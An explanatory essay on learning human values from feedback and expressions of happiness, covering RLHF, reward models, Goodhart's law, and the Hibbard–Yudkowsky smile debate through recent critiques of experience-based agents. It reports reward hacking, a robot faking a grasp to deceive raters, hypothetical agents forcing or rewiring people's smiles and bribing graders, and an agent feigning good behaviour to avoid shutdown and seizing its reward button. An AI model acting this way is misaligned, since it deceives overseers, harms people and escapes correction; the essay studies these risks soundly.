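# Learning human values from behaviour and expressions of happiness: how learned proxies diverge from what people want

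## How a machine can be trained on signs of what people want

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to get machines to infer what people want from evidence such as their choices, how they look and sound, and their answers to questions. The usual alternative is for a programmer to write the goal down, but nobody knows how to do that for much of what people care about. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, whose goal would have to be a formula over its sensor readings. A programmer can write a simple formula that roughly describes a clean table, but a robot that pursues it will often satisfy the formula without producing the result people wanted. People can recognise a clean table when they see one, and value learning tries to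 use that ability.

In 2001, before the current training methods existed, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed machines that would learn to recognise human happiness and use it as their reward. A more modest version of this idea is now a standard part of making language models, the programs behind chatbots. People compare a chatbot's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer.

### From labelled examples to a learned reward

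Supervised learning starts from examples that someone has already labelled with the right answer. Suppose a team collects ten thousand photographs of faces and labels each one "smiling" or "not smiling". A program then adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels. The result is a classifier, a program that sorts new photographs into the two groups. Since a program could score perfectly by memorising the photographs, the team keeps some out of training and measures accuracy on those. A score of 95% on the held-out photographs is good evidence of how accurate the classifier will be on others from the same source, but much weaker evidence of its accuracy on other kinds of photographs, such as faces at night or in cartoons.

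In reinforcement learning, an agent, meaning a program that acts, learns from scores rather than from correct answers. It takes an action in some situation and receives a number. The rule that gives each outcome or action its number is called the reward function, and training pushes the agent towards whatever makes the total as large as possible. Bista points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the agent therefore learns only how well its own action scored, never which action would have been best, and that what it does now determines what it will see next. The total also adds up over time. In Bista's running example, a drone with a low battery earns a high reward by hovering over a crowd of network users, but it can leave to recharge, giving up reward now to collect more later.

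Christiano and colleagues combined the two methods. Their agents began by moving more or less at random. From time to time, a person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second network, the reward predictor, learned from these picks by supervised learning, with part of the data held out to check it. The agent then practised by reinforcement learning, with the predictor's output as its reward at every step. All of this ran at once, so new behaviour led to new clips, and new picks corrected the predictor. DeepMind (2017), which carried out the work with OpenAI, described the use of the predictor's reward as the departure from classic reinforcement learning, in which the reward comes from the environment.

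Researchers put a predictor between the person and the agent because reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to score. With the predictor, people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward function by hand, and the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly.

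On eight standard robotics tasks, agents that learned from 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that had access to the true reward. Results on Atari video games were more mixed, and in Qbert the agent that learned from human comparisons never got past the first level. Still, the method clearly worked on tasks for which it is hard to see how anyone would have written a formula.

"Reward model" is now the usual name for a trained network that predicts how people would judge an output and whose prediction serves as the reward.

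### Choices, expressions and judgements

The evidence about what people want comes in three main forms.

A program can learn from the choices people make, such as which road a driver takes or what a shopper leaves on the shelf. If it assumes that people act more or less in pursuit of what they value, it can work backwards from their behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. When the program learns from deliberate demonstrations, it is limited to tasks that people can demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues mention that nobody can demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one.

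People also produce affect signals, which are outward or bodily signs of feeling such as facial expression, tone of voice and heart rate. They do this constantly and without effort.

People also make explicit judgements when asked. They rate an answer out of ten, press a thumbs-up button, or say which of two clips is better. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores.

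Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers on human feedback. They describe an existing division between explicit feedback, which a person gives consciously and a reward model can use directly, and implicit feedback, such as facial expressions, which needs processing first. They consider the division too broad and replace it with nine dimensions, but it matters for smiles because learning from a face takes more inferences than learning from a comparison. With a comparison, a program only has to infer a person's preference from their choice. With a face, it has to identify the expression in an image, infer the feeling from the expression, and then infer what the person was pleased or displeased about, and it can go wrong at each step.

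Researchers can also treat all of this evidence alike by describing each piece of feedback as a person's choice from a set of options. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines the set for each type. A comparison is a choice between two clips, a rating is a choice from the range of numbers the person could have given one clip, a correction is a choice among possible changes to what the agent did, and a demonstration is a choice among all the courses of behaviour the person could have shown. The same mathematics then covers every type, assuming that people choose based on their preferences. That assumption is reasonable for someone comparing clips but seems weaker for a smile. Most people do not choose a smile from a set of expressions, and when they do, out of politeness for example, they are not reporting their preferences.

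### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the name for this approach as developers apply it to language models, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions at all. They then collect people's comparisons between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally they use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The second step needs a rule that connects scores to comparisons, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

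P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the probability that the person picks A is one half. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the result, so a reward model fitted this way ranks answers but has no score that marks an answer as good enough.

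The formula also simplifies by assuming that everyone's choices reflect a single scale of quality. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that the people making the comparisons differ in expertise, attention and values, and that a model that doesn't account for these differences can give a biased estimate of what the intended users want. Christiano and colleagues made a small allowance for human error by assuming that people chose at random one time in ten.

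In the third step, developers usually limit how much the system changes by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. This measures, in nats, how far the trained system's outputs have moved from those of the system it started as. Lambert reports that most RLHF in 2026 uses such a penalty. RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and programming, developers can often have a program check the answer and use the result as the reward, with no model of human opinion. They still use human judgement where no such check exists, such as for tone, helpfulness and safety.

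### Proxies under pressure

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as a count of smiles or a reward model's score. How well a proxy works depends on how a system learned it and on what happens once another system starts to pursue it.

Examples rarely settle what a program should learn from them. Liu and colleagues give an illustration from PRISM, a collection of conversations and ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. When someone asked who the South African president was, one language model replied with just the name Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was also longer, more courteous and more cautious. A reward model that had learned "longer is better" would therefore fit this comparison as well as one that had learned "correct is better".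 More comparisons would rule out some of these readings, but hardly all of them. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one generalisation over others that fit the same examples. Lambert lists length bias among the known problems of RLHF.

A related difficulty is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later meets or creates. An agent trained with a reward model can create this shift itself, because training changes its behaviour, and the new behaviour may resemble nothing that people ever compared. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training and did not update the reward model afterwards. In the table-tennis game Pong, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. This led to extremely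 long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches for outcomes that score highly on its objective. Each predicted score is the true value of an answer plus some error. Over the answers that people compared, the errors may well average out to zero. But a system that picks the highest-scoring of a thousand answers is selecting both for real quality and for errors that raise the score. The more answers it searches, the more likely it is to find one whose score is mostly error. Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough to show that a reward model is safe to optimise, because the search favours the kinds of answers on which the model may be unreliable.

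The general form of this observation is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. His version was that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) illustrate the law with exams. Marks normally reflect knowledge of the subject, but a student with a strong enough incentive may cheat, which raises the mark without adding any knowledge.

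The law describes a tendency, and Karwowski and colleagues tried to measure its strength. They generated many small simulated worlds, each with a true reward function and a series of proxies that resembled it to varying degrees, and trained agents on the proxies under increasing optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward reached a peak and then fell as the pressure increased, an effect they call common but not universal. This figure can't be assumed to hold for chatbots or robots, because it comes from worlds with at most a few hundred states and randomly drawn rewards. The experiments do show that the true reward need not decline when a system optimises an imperfect proxy as hard as it can.

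### The waiter and the smile counter

A restaurant owner might want satisfied customers but have no way to measure satisfaction. She could put a camera in the dining room, connect it to a smile classifier, and pay the waiter for each smiling customer. The count of smiles is the proxy and the waiter is the agent. The scheme would probably work for a while, because the easiest way to get more smiles is to give better service. It can still fail in three ways.

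1. The camera misreads the sign. It counts a man squinting into the sun, or a grinning face on somebody's T-shirt, and nobody has smiled at all.
2. The camera reads the sign correctly, but the sign does not mean satisfaction. A customer whose soup was cold smiles at the waiter out of politeness.
3. The sign comes about by a route nobody wanted. The waiter lets laughing gas into the dining room. The smiles are real and the camera counts them correctly. The customers may even feel wonderful, but they did not come for this, and the owner did not mean to pay for it.

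The three failures call for different remedies. A better classifier helps with misreading (failure 1), and a test on held-out photographs will show how much, at least for scenes like those in the photographs. It doesn't help with the polite customer (failure 2), where the owner needs another kind of evidence, such as whether people come back. Even an instrument that measured pleasure directly and without error would not solve the problem of the laughing gas (failure 3). The owner avoids that problem mostly because waiters have no gas or have other reasons not to use it, neither of which depends on the camera.

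Optimisation pressure also affects the failures differently. Misread faces and polite smiles occur even if the waiter isn't trying to raise the count, though a waiter who studies the camera can make them far more common, for example by handing out T-shirts with faces on them. The gas is used only when somebody is looking for ways to raise the count.

OpenAI reported a case from its work on human comparisons. A robot was supposed to grasp objects while people judged its attempts through a camera. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping, and people approved. Failure 3 seems to describe this best, because the robot learned during training to create the misleading view, which earned approval in a way nobody had intended. Failure 2 could also apply, since the approval did not mean that the robot had grasped anything. The researchers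 dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to judge.

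## The proposal to reward machines for human happiness

Bill Hibbard worked mainly on data visualization at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a short column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) predicted that within about a hundred years people would build machines much more intelligent than themselves. He expected one or a few of them to run on the servers behind everyday objects and talk with billions of people at once. He thought people would understand such a machine about as well as pets understand their owners, so he wanted its designers to decide beforehand what it would value.

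### Learned emotions instead of laws

The best-known rules for robots are Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, from 1942. They forbid a robot to harm a human being, require it to obey orders unless they would cause such harm, and let it protect itself only when that conflicts with neither duty. Hibbard thought that laws would fail because they are always ambiguous, which is why human societies need judges to apply them. He worried that a machine would act as a "super-intelligent lawyer", searching for loopholes in the laws that governed it. He also compared laws to expert systems, programs whose authors tried to build intelligence out of written rules. He thought that approach did not work.

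His alternative came from biology. Animals have built-in values, such as eating and avoiding pain, which encourage or discourage whatever they have just done, and this is how they learn. Hibbard called these values emotions. A learning machine needs some too, and its designers can choose them. He wanted its basic emotion to be love for all humans, by which he meant wanting people to be happy and prosper, and he proposed two steps:

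1. Build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Hard-wire the result into more complex machines, so that human happiness reinforces their behaviour and unhappiness discourages it.

The first step of Hibbard's proposal trains a classifier on signals of emotion, and the second uses the classifier as a reward function. The reward predictor that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017 has the same role, but it kept learning while the agent trained, whereas Hibbard's classifier would stay fixed. Hibbard also suggested that the machines could learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and treat those predictions as values.

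Hibbard warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because that could reward it for the deaths of unhappy people. Suppose five people rate their happiness at 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3 out of ten, an average of 7. If the unhappiest one dies, the average rises to 8, although nobody is any happier. Hibbard instead wanted the machine to value each person, as a mother values each of her children and gives her energy to the one who needs it. He also thought it dangerous for a machine to want human company, since people may prefer to be alone, and suggested rewarding it when people want to be with it. Above all, he believed it should have no values that served its own interests.

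Hibbard had already noticed one unwanted way for a machine to raise its score. He treated it as a mistake in adding up happiness, and in the 2001 column he did not consider what else might produce the expressions the machine would count.

### Smiley faces and tanks

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, asked for comments on a draft chapter about the risks of AI, which used Hibbard's two steps as an example of technical failure. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) quotes the passage that annoyed him, in which Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class, and whether the galaxy would then "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Such pictures would take almost no material, so if each one counted as a smile, a powerful machine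 could earn far more reward by making them than by making anyone happy.

Yudkowsky supported this with a story about tanks, which he told at more length in *Magical Categories* (2008). In that version, researchers working for the US Army took 200 photographs of forest, half of them with camouflaged tanks among the trees. They trained a neural network on 100 photographs and tested it on the other 100, and it sorted every one correctly. The Pentagon then tried the network on its own photographs and found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

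The story may be apocryphal. Yudkowsky had come across several versions and never found an original source, so it isn't evidence of how often such failures happen. It does illustrate how a system can pass a proper test and still have learned the wrong thing. The held-out photographs came from the same cloudy and sunny days as the training photographs, so they could not reveal the mistake. Reward models that favour longer answers are a better-documented example of the same kind of error.

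In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email of 5 June to Yudkowsky and several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never proposed using networks like the army's. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognise human expressions more accurately than a person does, and tiny smiley faces would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he called it a contradiction that Yudkowsky's machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face. He added that even simple neural networks can learn that distinction if trained to.

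Yudkowsky (2006) answered the next day that all supervised learning had this weakness, and that even a network the size of a galaxy would have made the army's mistake. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote, so there is no separate machine to check whether the code does what the programmers meant. He also explained why the programmers would not correct the mistake in time. While the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody can label one "not a smile". Once it can make them, an enormous number of tiny smiles outweighs people's frowns.

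Hibbard's 2001 design separates planning the machine's actions from deciding what counts as a smile. Simple machines learn the recogniser, and the complex machine receives it ready-made. The complex machine could therefore know that a smiley face is not a person and still earn reward for making one. The charge of contradiction would be strong only if the same intelligence did both tasks. Hibbard's other claim, that the recogniser itself would be better than a human, needs a different answer.

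### Telling things apart and sorting them

In an email of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky accepted that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human smile. Any program can do this by comparing the numbers that make up the two images. But the numbers also differ between two photographs of the same smiling woman taken from slightly different angles, and the trainer wants both in the "smile" group. Sorting the images therefore requires a rule about which differences matter, which the images do not contain.

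He illustrated this with two small sets of examples, one that the machine trains on while it is still weak and one that it encounters after it has become superintelligent. In the *Magical Categories* version, each set has eleven items. The later set includes nanofactories, imagined machines that build things out of molecules. The table shows how two possible rules would sort the items in both sets.

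| Items | Rule: a person smiling | Rule: anything shaped like a smile |
|---|---|---|
| Training: 3 smiles | smile | smile |
| Training: 4 frowns, 2 cats, 1 boat, 1 car | not a smile | not a smile |
| Later: 1 smile | smile | smile |
| Later: 2 frowns, 2 cats, 2 galaxies, 2 nanofactories | not a smile | not a smile |
| Later: 2 molecular smiley faces | not a smile | smile |

Both rules classify every training example correctly, so greater intelligence does not help the machine choose between them. The choice depends on the machine's inductive bias, which may not match what the trainer had in mind.

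Better training examples help to some extent. The 2006 version of the training set had dogs where the later one has frowns, so the rule "anything with a human face" would also have fitted it. Frowns rule that out, and smiley faces labelled "not a smile" would rule out the mistake in the table. Hibbard makes this point about training, and it is correct for smiley faces. Yudkowsky objects that the trainers have to think of each troublesome case beforehand, and he gives a tiny, very realistic sculpture of a face as another example. He calls the category Hibbard wanted "unnatural" because its boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it.

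The two sets of examples show that the wrong rule can fit the training data, but they do not show whether, or how often, a particular learning method would produce it. This is a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky's galaxy full of smiley faces suggests.

Hibbard gave his fullest answer three days later, in an email of 15 June 2006. He pointed out that people agree very widely about how to classify things and depend on that agreement whenever they talk. If a sufficiently intelligent machine is rewarded for agreeing with humans about categories, it will learn the categories that humans use. People disagree about some cases, but hardly anyone thinks a molecular smiley face is a human being. This is a much better argument than the one about contradiction, because Hibbard explains where the missing information would come from. It also makes the proposal depend entirely on the machine's ability to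 recognise agreement.

### What Hibbard had changed, and what he asked for

By 2006 Hibbard no longer defended the hard-wired recogniser. He had replaced that proposal in 2004 and complained that Yudkowsky was still criticising it. He said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 column, but he was not convinced that the old design had to fail. Yudkowsky kept the 2001 passage because he could find no equally clear summary in the later papers and thought the new design had the same fault. He promised to add a footnote mentioning the change and directing readers to Hibbard's reply.

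Hibbard also wanted a general argument rather than one example. He wrote that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem and that many algorithms can solve it. He counted evolution and the scientific method among its instances. The failure of one primitive network therefore shows little about the rest. If Yudkowsky believed that the approach must fail, Hibbard wanted him to show either that it could not produce intelligence or that the intelligence it produced would be unfriendly to people. Yudkowsky replied that he was discussing friendliness and that his reasons were general. His reasons were general, but they supported the claim that failure was possible and hard to detect, whereas Hibbard had asked him to show that it was inevitable.

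Hibbard asked Yudkowsky, if he had to use an example, to choose a machine that met six conditions. Three concern how the machine adds up happiness. It should count a dead person as maximally unhappy, combine people's scores in a way that gives it no reason to change the size of the population, and give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Two more require it to model what makes each person happy in the long term and how people affect one another. Finally, it should recognise humans and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keep relearning how to do so as humanity changes.

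Yudkowsky compared the list to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. That seems too harsh a judgement of how the list treats the dead, which fixes the fault Hibbard found in 2001. If the unhappiest of the five people dies and counts as 0, the average falls from 7 to 6.4. But the condition about recognition describes the result everyone wants without explaining how to get it. Yudkowsky suggested replacing "recognize as accurately as any human" with "classify in the same way humans do", and Hibbard agreed that this was better.

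### The two-layer design

Hibbard's 2004 proposal, which he quoted in his email of 5 June, has two learning processes that run at the same time. One learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the humans it currently recognises agree with it. The other learns how to behave, and is rewarded for human happiness as the first process currently defines it. If the recogniser mistakes a grimace for a smile, people can correct it, and the machine's behaviour then follows the corrected definition. Hibbard thought this was safer than a fixed recogniser because the world would change, especially once intelligent machines were changing it. His view gets some support from Christiano and colleagues, who saw endless Pong rallies when they did not update their reward model.

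Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference from the 2001 design. A machine that seeks human agreement has to learn from examples how to recognise it, just as it would learn to recognise smiles. In June 2006 he imagined tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" In *Magical Categories* the machine mass-produces things that, by its own standards, resemble programmers calling hydrogen atoms happy, and hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

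Another weakness is that the design, as worded, counts agreement only from those the machine currently recognises as human, so a mistake about who is human could reinforce itself. If the machine began to accept talking dolls as people, the dolls' approval would confirm the mistake. Real people could still object, but their objections would have to outweigh the dolls' approval. Continual correction is therefore most useful while people supply nearly all of the feedback, and much less useful once the machine can manufacture it.

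### Real smiles obtained by force

*Magical Categories* makes a separate objection that applies even if the recogniser counts exactly the expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so the design seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile" and start making copies. The laughing gas in the restaurant is another example of this problem.

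In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) quotes his 2001 proposal and concedes that it may cause machines to alter humans "to increase their expressions of happiness". He links the problem to earlier work by the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Dewey. Hutter had written that a machine that gets its reward from people might manipulate or threaten them. Dewey had written in 2011 that a learning agent might change its surroundings to raise its reward, whether or not that served anyone's goals.

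His replacement divides the work between two machines. One watches people for a period that its designers choose, builds a model of the world and the people in it, and takes no actions. The other acts. To evaluate a possible future, it uses the model to predict how people would rate that future between 0 and 1, then averages the ratings. Hibbard saw that the machine could still corrupt this process by changing people so that they gave higher ratings. He therefore proposed that people as they are at one time should judge outcomes at another. If the judges are people as they were before the machine acted, drugging them afterwards does not raise the ratings. This meets the forced-smile objection more directly than anything in the 2006 emails, but it relies on a model accurate enough to predict what billions of people would say about futures they have never seen.

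### The same idea in 2025

David Silver led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of the modern field. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems cannot go far beyond human knowledge if their rewards come from people who judge an action before seeing its consequences. Such a judge will not reward a good strategy that looks wrong. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happened. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's could be exam results. People can also report consequences, such as whether a cake tasted good or how much a headache hurts.

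No single measure suits every purpose, so a neural network would choose and combine measures. A user might ask to get fitter, and the network would turn heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked into one number for the agent to maximise. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, in which the upper level optimises for user feedback and the lower level for the measured signals.

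Silver and Sutton's design resembles Hibbard's two layers. In both, people's responses train the part of the system that defines the reward, and that part then trains behaviour. In Hibbard's design, people confirm what happiness is and the machine pursues it for everyone, whereas Silver and Sutton's agent pursues whatever one user has asked for, and the user's satisfaction determines which measures count.

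Silver and Sutton also share Hibbard's confidence that mistakes can be corrected. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine with the goal of making paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. They suggest that signs of human concern could change the machine's reward before that happened. They also say, however, that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

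Work on agents that learn from experience is now attracting investment. In January, Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver had founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence. In April, Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor, announced its backing for the company, which aims to build agents that discover knowledge beyond what human data contain. The company will not necessarily use satisfaction or happiness as a reward.

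Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, criticises the chapter in detail in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He asks how a very capable agent could maximise each of the proposed rewards. It could strap the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise on pain of death. It could bribe or threaten whoever runs the Spanish exam. Byrnes also quotes a podcast in which Silver described a system that would support human well-being by understanding people's "distress signals and their happiness signals". Byrnes replies that the agent could force or modify people to give more signals of happiness and fewer of distress, as in the 2008 example of the forced smile.

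Byrnes does not think the upper level solves this. He pictures a user pressing "good" and "bad" buttons to select one reward function from a large range. Choosing skilfully does not help if every function in the range would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible. He admits that he may have misread a vague description. His claim about the whole range also rests on worked examples, not a proof, though he offers to find the flaw in any reward function anyone writes down.

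Byrnes adds to Yudkowsky's answer to the hope that developers can correct agents gradually. Developers today train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves and change the reward. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a good while, but to fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat its own correction as an obstacle, because it can then behave well until nobody is able to switch it off. He does not make the same claim about the chatbots of 2025, which he thought got most of their friendliness from imitating human writing.

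These scenarios all assume that the agent pursues its reward, but Byrnes notes that it may not. A person may refuse an addictive drug, even though their brain would reward taking it, because they have learned to value other things. A machine trained on smiles might likewise learn to pursue something else. Byrnes finds this little reassurance, because nobody has given a reason to expect that what it pursued instead would be good for people.

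On 25 April 2025 Byrnes added a link to a reply from Sutton on the social network X. Speaking more generally in Shanghai that September, Sutton said that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI and benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). That claim is about people's motives and does not address the argument about forced signals.

A commenter on Byrnes's post raised a more substantial objection. An agent that cheats on its rewards is not much use, the commenter argued, so developers may have to solve the problem before they can build very capable agents. Byrnes replied that they could get by without solving it. The owner could keep a reward button and press it only after checking that the work had succeeded, for instance once the money was in the bank. He thought this would make an agent very profitable until it became capable of seizing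 the button.

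## Poison, paperclips and happiness: what makes a category unnatural

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky called Hibbard's category "unnatural", a term he had defined in another blog post earlier the same day, 24 August 2008. A natural category is one that anyone would need to predict the world well, whatever they value. His example is the "blegg", an imaginary object that is purple, egg-shaped, furred, flexible and opaque. Someone who has handled many bleggs can see another purple, egg-shaped object across the room and predict that it will bend. Anyone making that prediction needs the same category, whether they love bleggs or hate them.

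The boundary of an unnatural category, by contrast, depends on the values of whoever draws it. Yudkowsky thought the most unnatural categories were usually values themselves, such as happiness, but his first example was poison, which seems like a natural category.

### Poison, death and happiness

Nobody can tell which of hemlock, cyanide, carrots and water are poisonous just by looking at them. "Poisonous" describes what a substance does to a human body, so the test is whether a dose kills someone. The test has to exclude other ways a substance can kill, since a ton of carrots dropped on someone's head would also be fatal. If everyone agrees on whether a person is dead, an experiment can settle whether a substance is a fatal poison.

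Yudkowsky then imagines a poison that destroys one kidney and another that destroys most of the brain, leaving just enough to keep the body breathing while a hospital feeds it. Most people would call the kidney poison dangerous and the brain poison fatal, even though both victims keep breathing. Yudkowsky argues that people don't need this distinction to make predictions, and that they draw it because they care much more about brains than about kidneys.

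The example is weaker than he suggests. A biologist who did not care about people would still want to distinguish the two poisons, because losing a brain changes almost everything a body will do next, while losing a kidney changes very little. But the biologist would have no particular need to class the breathing body with a corpse, and that step seems to depend on values.

A clearer example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage who died in 2005 after a long legal fight over whether to remove her feeding tube. Her body could breathe, but much of her cerebral cortex had turned to fluid. A DNA test could show that she was human, and giving her a maths problem could show that she was unable to answer it. Neither result can settle whether she was still a person, or whether removing the tube was murder, unless people have already agreed that DNA or the ability to answer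 is what matters. Yudkowsky thought the question was still meaningful, but that people had to settle it by moral argument.

He says the same of "true happiness", which he takes to mean happiness worth having. If electrodes permanently stimulated the pleasure centre of somebody's brain, whether people called this true happiness would tend to depend on whether they thought that kind of pleasure was good. Likewise, two observers could agree about the laughing gas the restaurant customers breathed, their smiles and their brain activity, and still disagree about whether the customers were truly happy.

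### Paperclips as a final goal

Yudkowsky argued that it would be hard to give a machine even the seemingly simple goal of making paperclips, as in the well-known thought experiment. In an office, anyone unsure whether an odd object is a paperclip can check whether it holds papers together. This test works because office workers want paperclips for that purpose. Someone who valued paperclips for their own sake might reject an object that held papers perfectly well.

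Suppose this person trains a machine on many paperclips, with staples and glue sticks as near misses, and finds that it sorts new objects correctly. They then make the learned concept the machine's goal. Years later, the machine works out how to build paperclip shapes from a few molecules. The trainer never thought of these, but if they had, they would have agonised for a while and decided that they were not real paperclips. The machine could not discover that decision by experimenting on the molecular shapes, so it fills the universe with them.

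Yudkowsky objects to the obvious repair, which is to have the machine ask the trainer and count as a paperclip whatever gets a "yes", because the machine would also have to learn what counts as "ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'". He made the same objection to Hibbard's two-layer design. The machine would have to know, for example, whether the trainer is still the same person after it has altered their brain. One reader of the post imagined defining "me" with a DNA sequence, brain scans and a detailed record of the person's life. A rival superintelligence might then simulate vast numbers of beings who fitted the description and desperately wanted pebbles sorted into heaps.

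Another reader explained why these problems rarely come up in ordinary speech. People choose concepts that suit the things around them, so two speakers can draw a boundary slightly differently and never notice, because nothing they encounter falls between the two versions. But a goal for a powerful machine has to cover everything the machine could make, including things that fall between them.

### Counting the ways to sort images

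*Magical Categories* supports the argument by counting possible concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, each either black or white, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" either includes or excludes each image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts.

The same calculation is easier to picture for an image two pixels on a side. Its four pixels allow 2^4 = 16 possible images and 2^16 = 65,536 rules for sorting them into "yes" and "no". Suppose a trainer labels ten of the images. Each label halves the number of rules that still fit, which leaves 2^6 = 64. For any one of the six unlabelled images, 32 of those rules sort it into "yes" and 32 into "no". After fifteen labels, two rules remain, and they classify the last image differently. A learner with no preference among the rules therefore learns nothing about images it has not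 seen. Yudkowsky points out that for the larger images, it would need at least 2^65,536 labelled examples.

Now suppose the learner has an inductive bias and considers only the six rules of the form "at least k pixels are black", with k from 0 to 5. If the trainer says yes to an image with two black pixels and no to an image with one, only "at least two" fits, and the learner can sort all sixteen images after seeing two. But the trainer may have meant "the top-left pixel is black", and both labels can be correct under that rule too. In that case, the same bias that let the learner generalize from two images makes it wrongly reject the image whose only black pixel is at the top left.

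Yudkowsky had made a similar calculation in an earlier post, *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*. With three kinds of sky and two options each for temperature, humidity and wind, there are 24 possible days and 16,777,216 ways to divide them into good and bad days for tennis. If a learner's rules can only require a particular value for each feature or ignore that feature, it has 109 rules to consider and needs few examples, but it can never learn "sunny or warm". He concluded that learning is "nearly all inductive bias".

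If so, this is true of people as well. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who studies how minds form concepts, discussed how babies learn words in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). A baby learns the word "apple" from one or two examples, although the number of possible rules for sorting images is as absurdly large for the baby as for a machine. Babies must therefore favour certain kinds of category before anyone teaches them the word. Wentworth wanted to know where that preference comes from and whether machines might share it.

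Neural networks clearly learn some kinds of data more easily than others. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, mentioned an experiment in which researchers trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. The networks memorised them, but took longer than they did to learn real images.

The number of possible concepts and Yudkowsky's two sets of examples both show that a learner can go wrong, but not how often it will. How often it does depends on how closely its bias matches the trainer's, which counting concepts does not measure.

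### Considerations that never affected the labels

Whatever the size of these numbers, Yudkowsky argues, a system cannot recover an opinion that had no effect on its training labels. His example is a system trained on pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece. Nobody then was breathing on life support with a brain half turned to fluid, so whoever labelled the pictures never had to consider what they thought about such a case. In his phrase, such considerations "cast no shadow" on the training data.

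This seems right if labels are all the system has. A Greek who thought life depended on breathing and a Greek who thought it depended on the mind would have labelled every picture the same way. But a system could also read what they wrote about the soul, or study how they treated people who had lost their reason, and might then predict that they would disagree about Schiavo. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's conclusion that a solution would have to go beyond learning from human-labelled examples. He called the general problem of changed circumstances "unpatchable" but not unsolvable.

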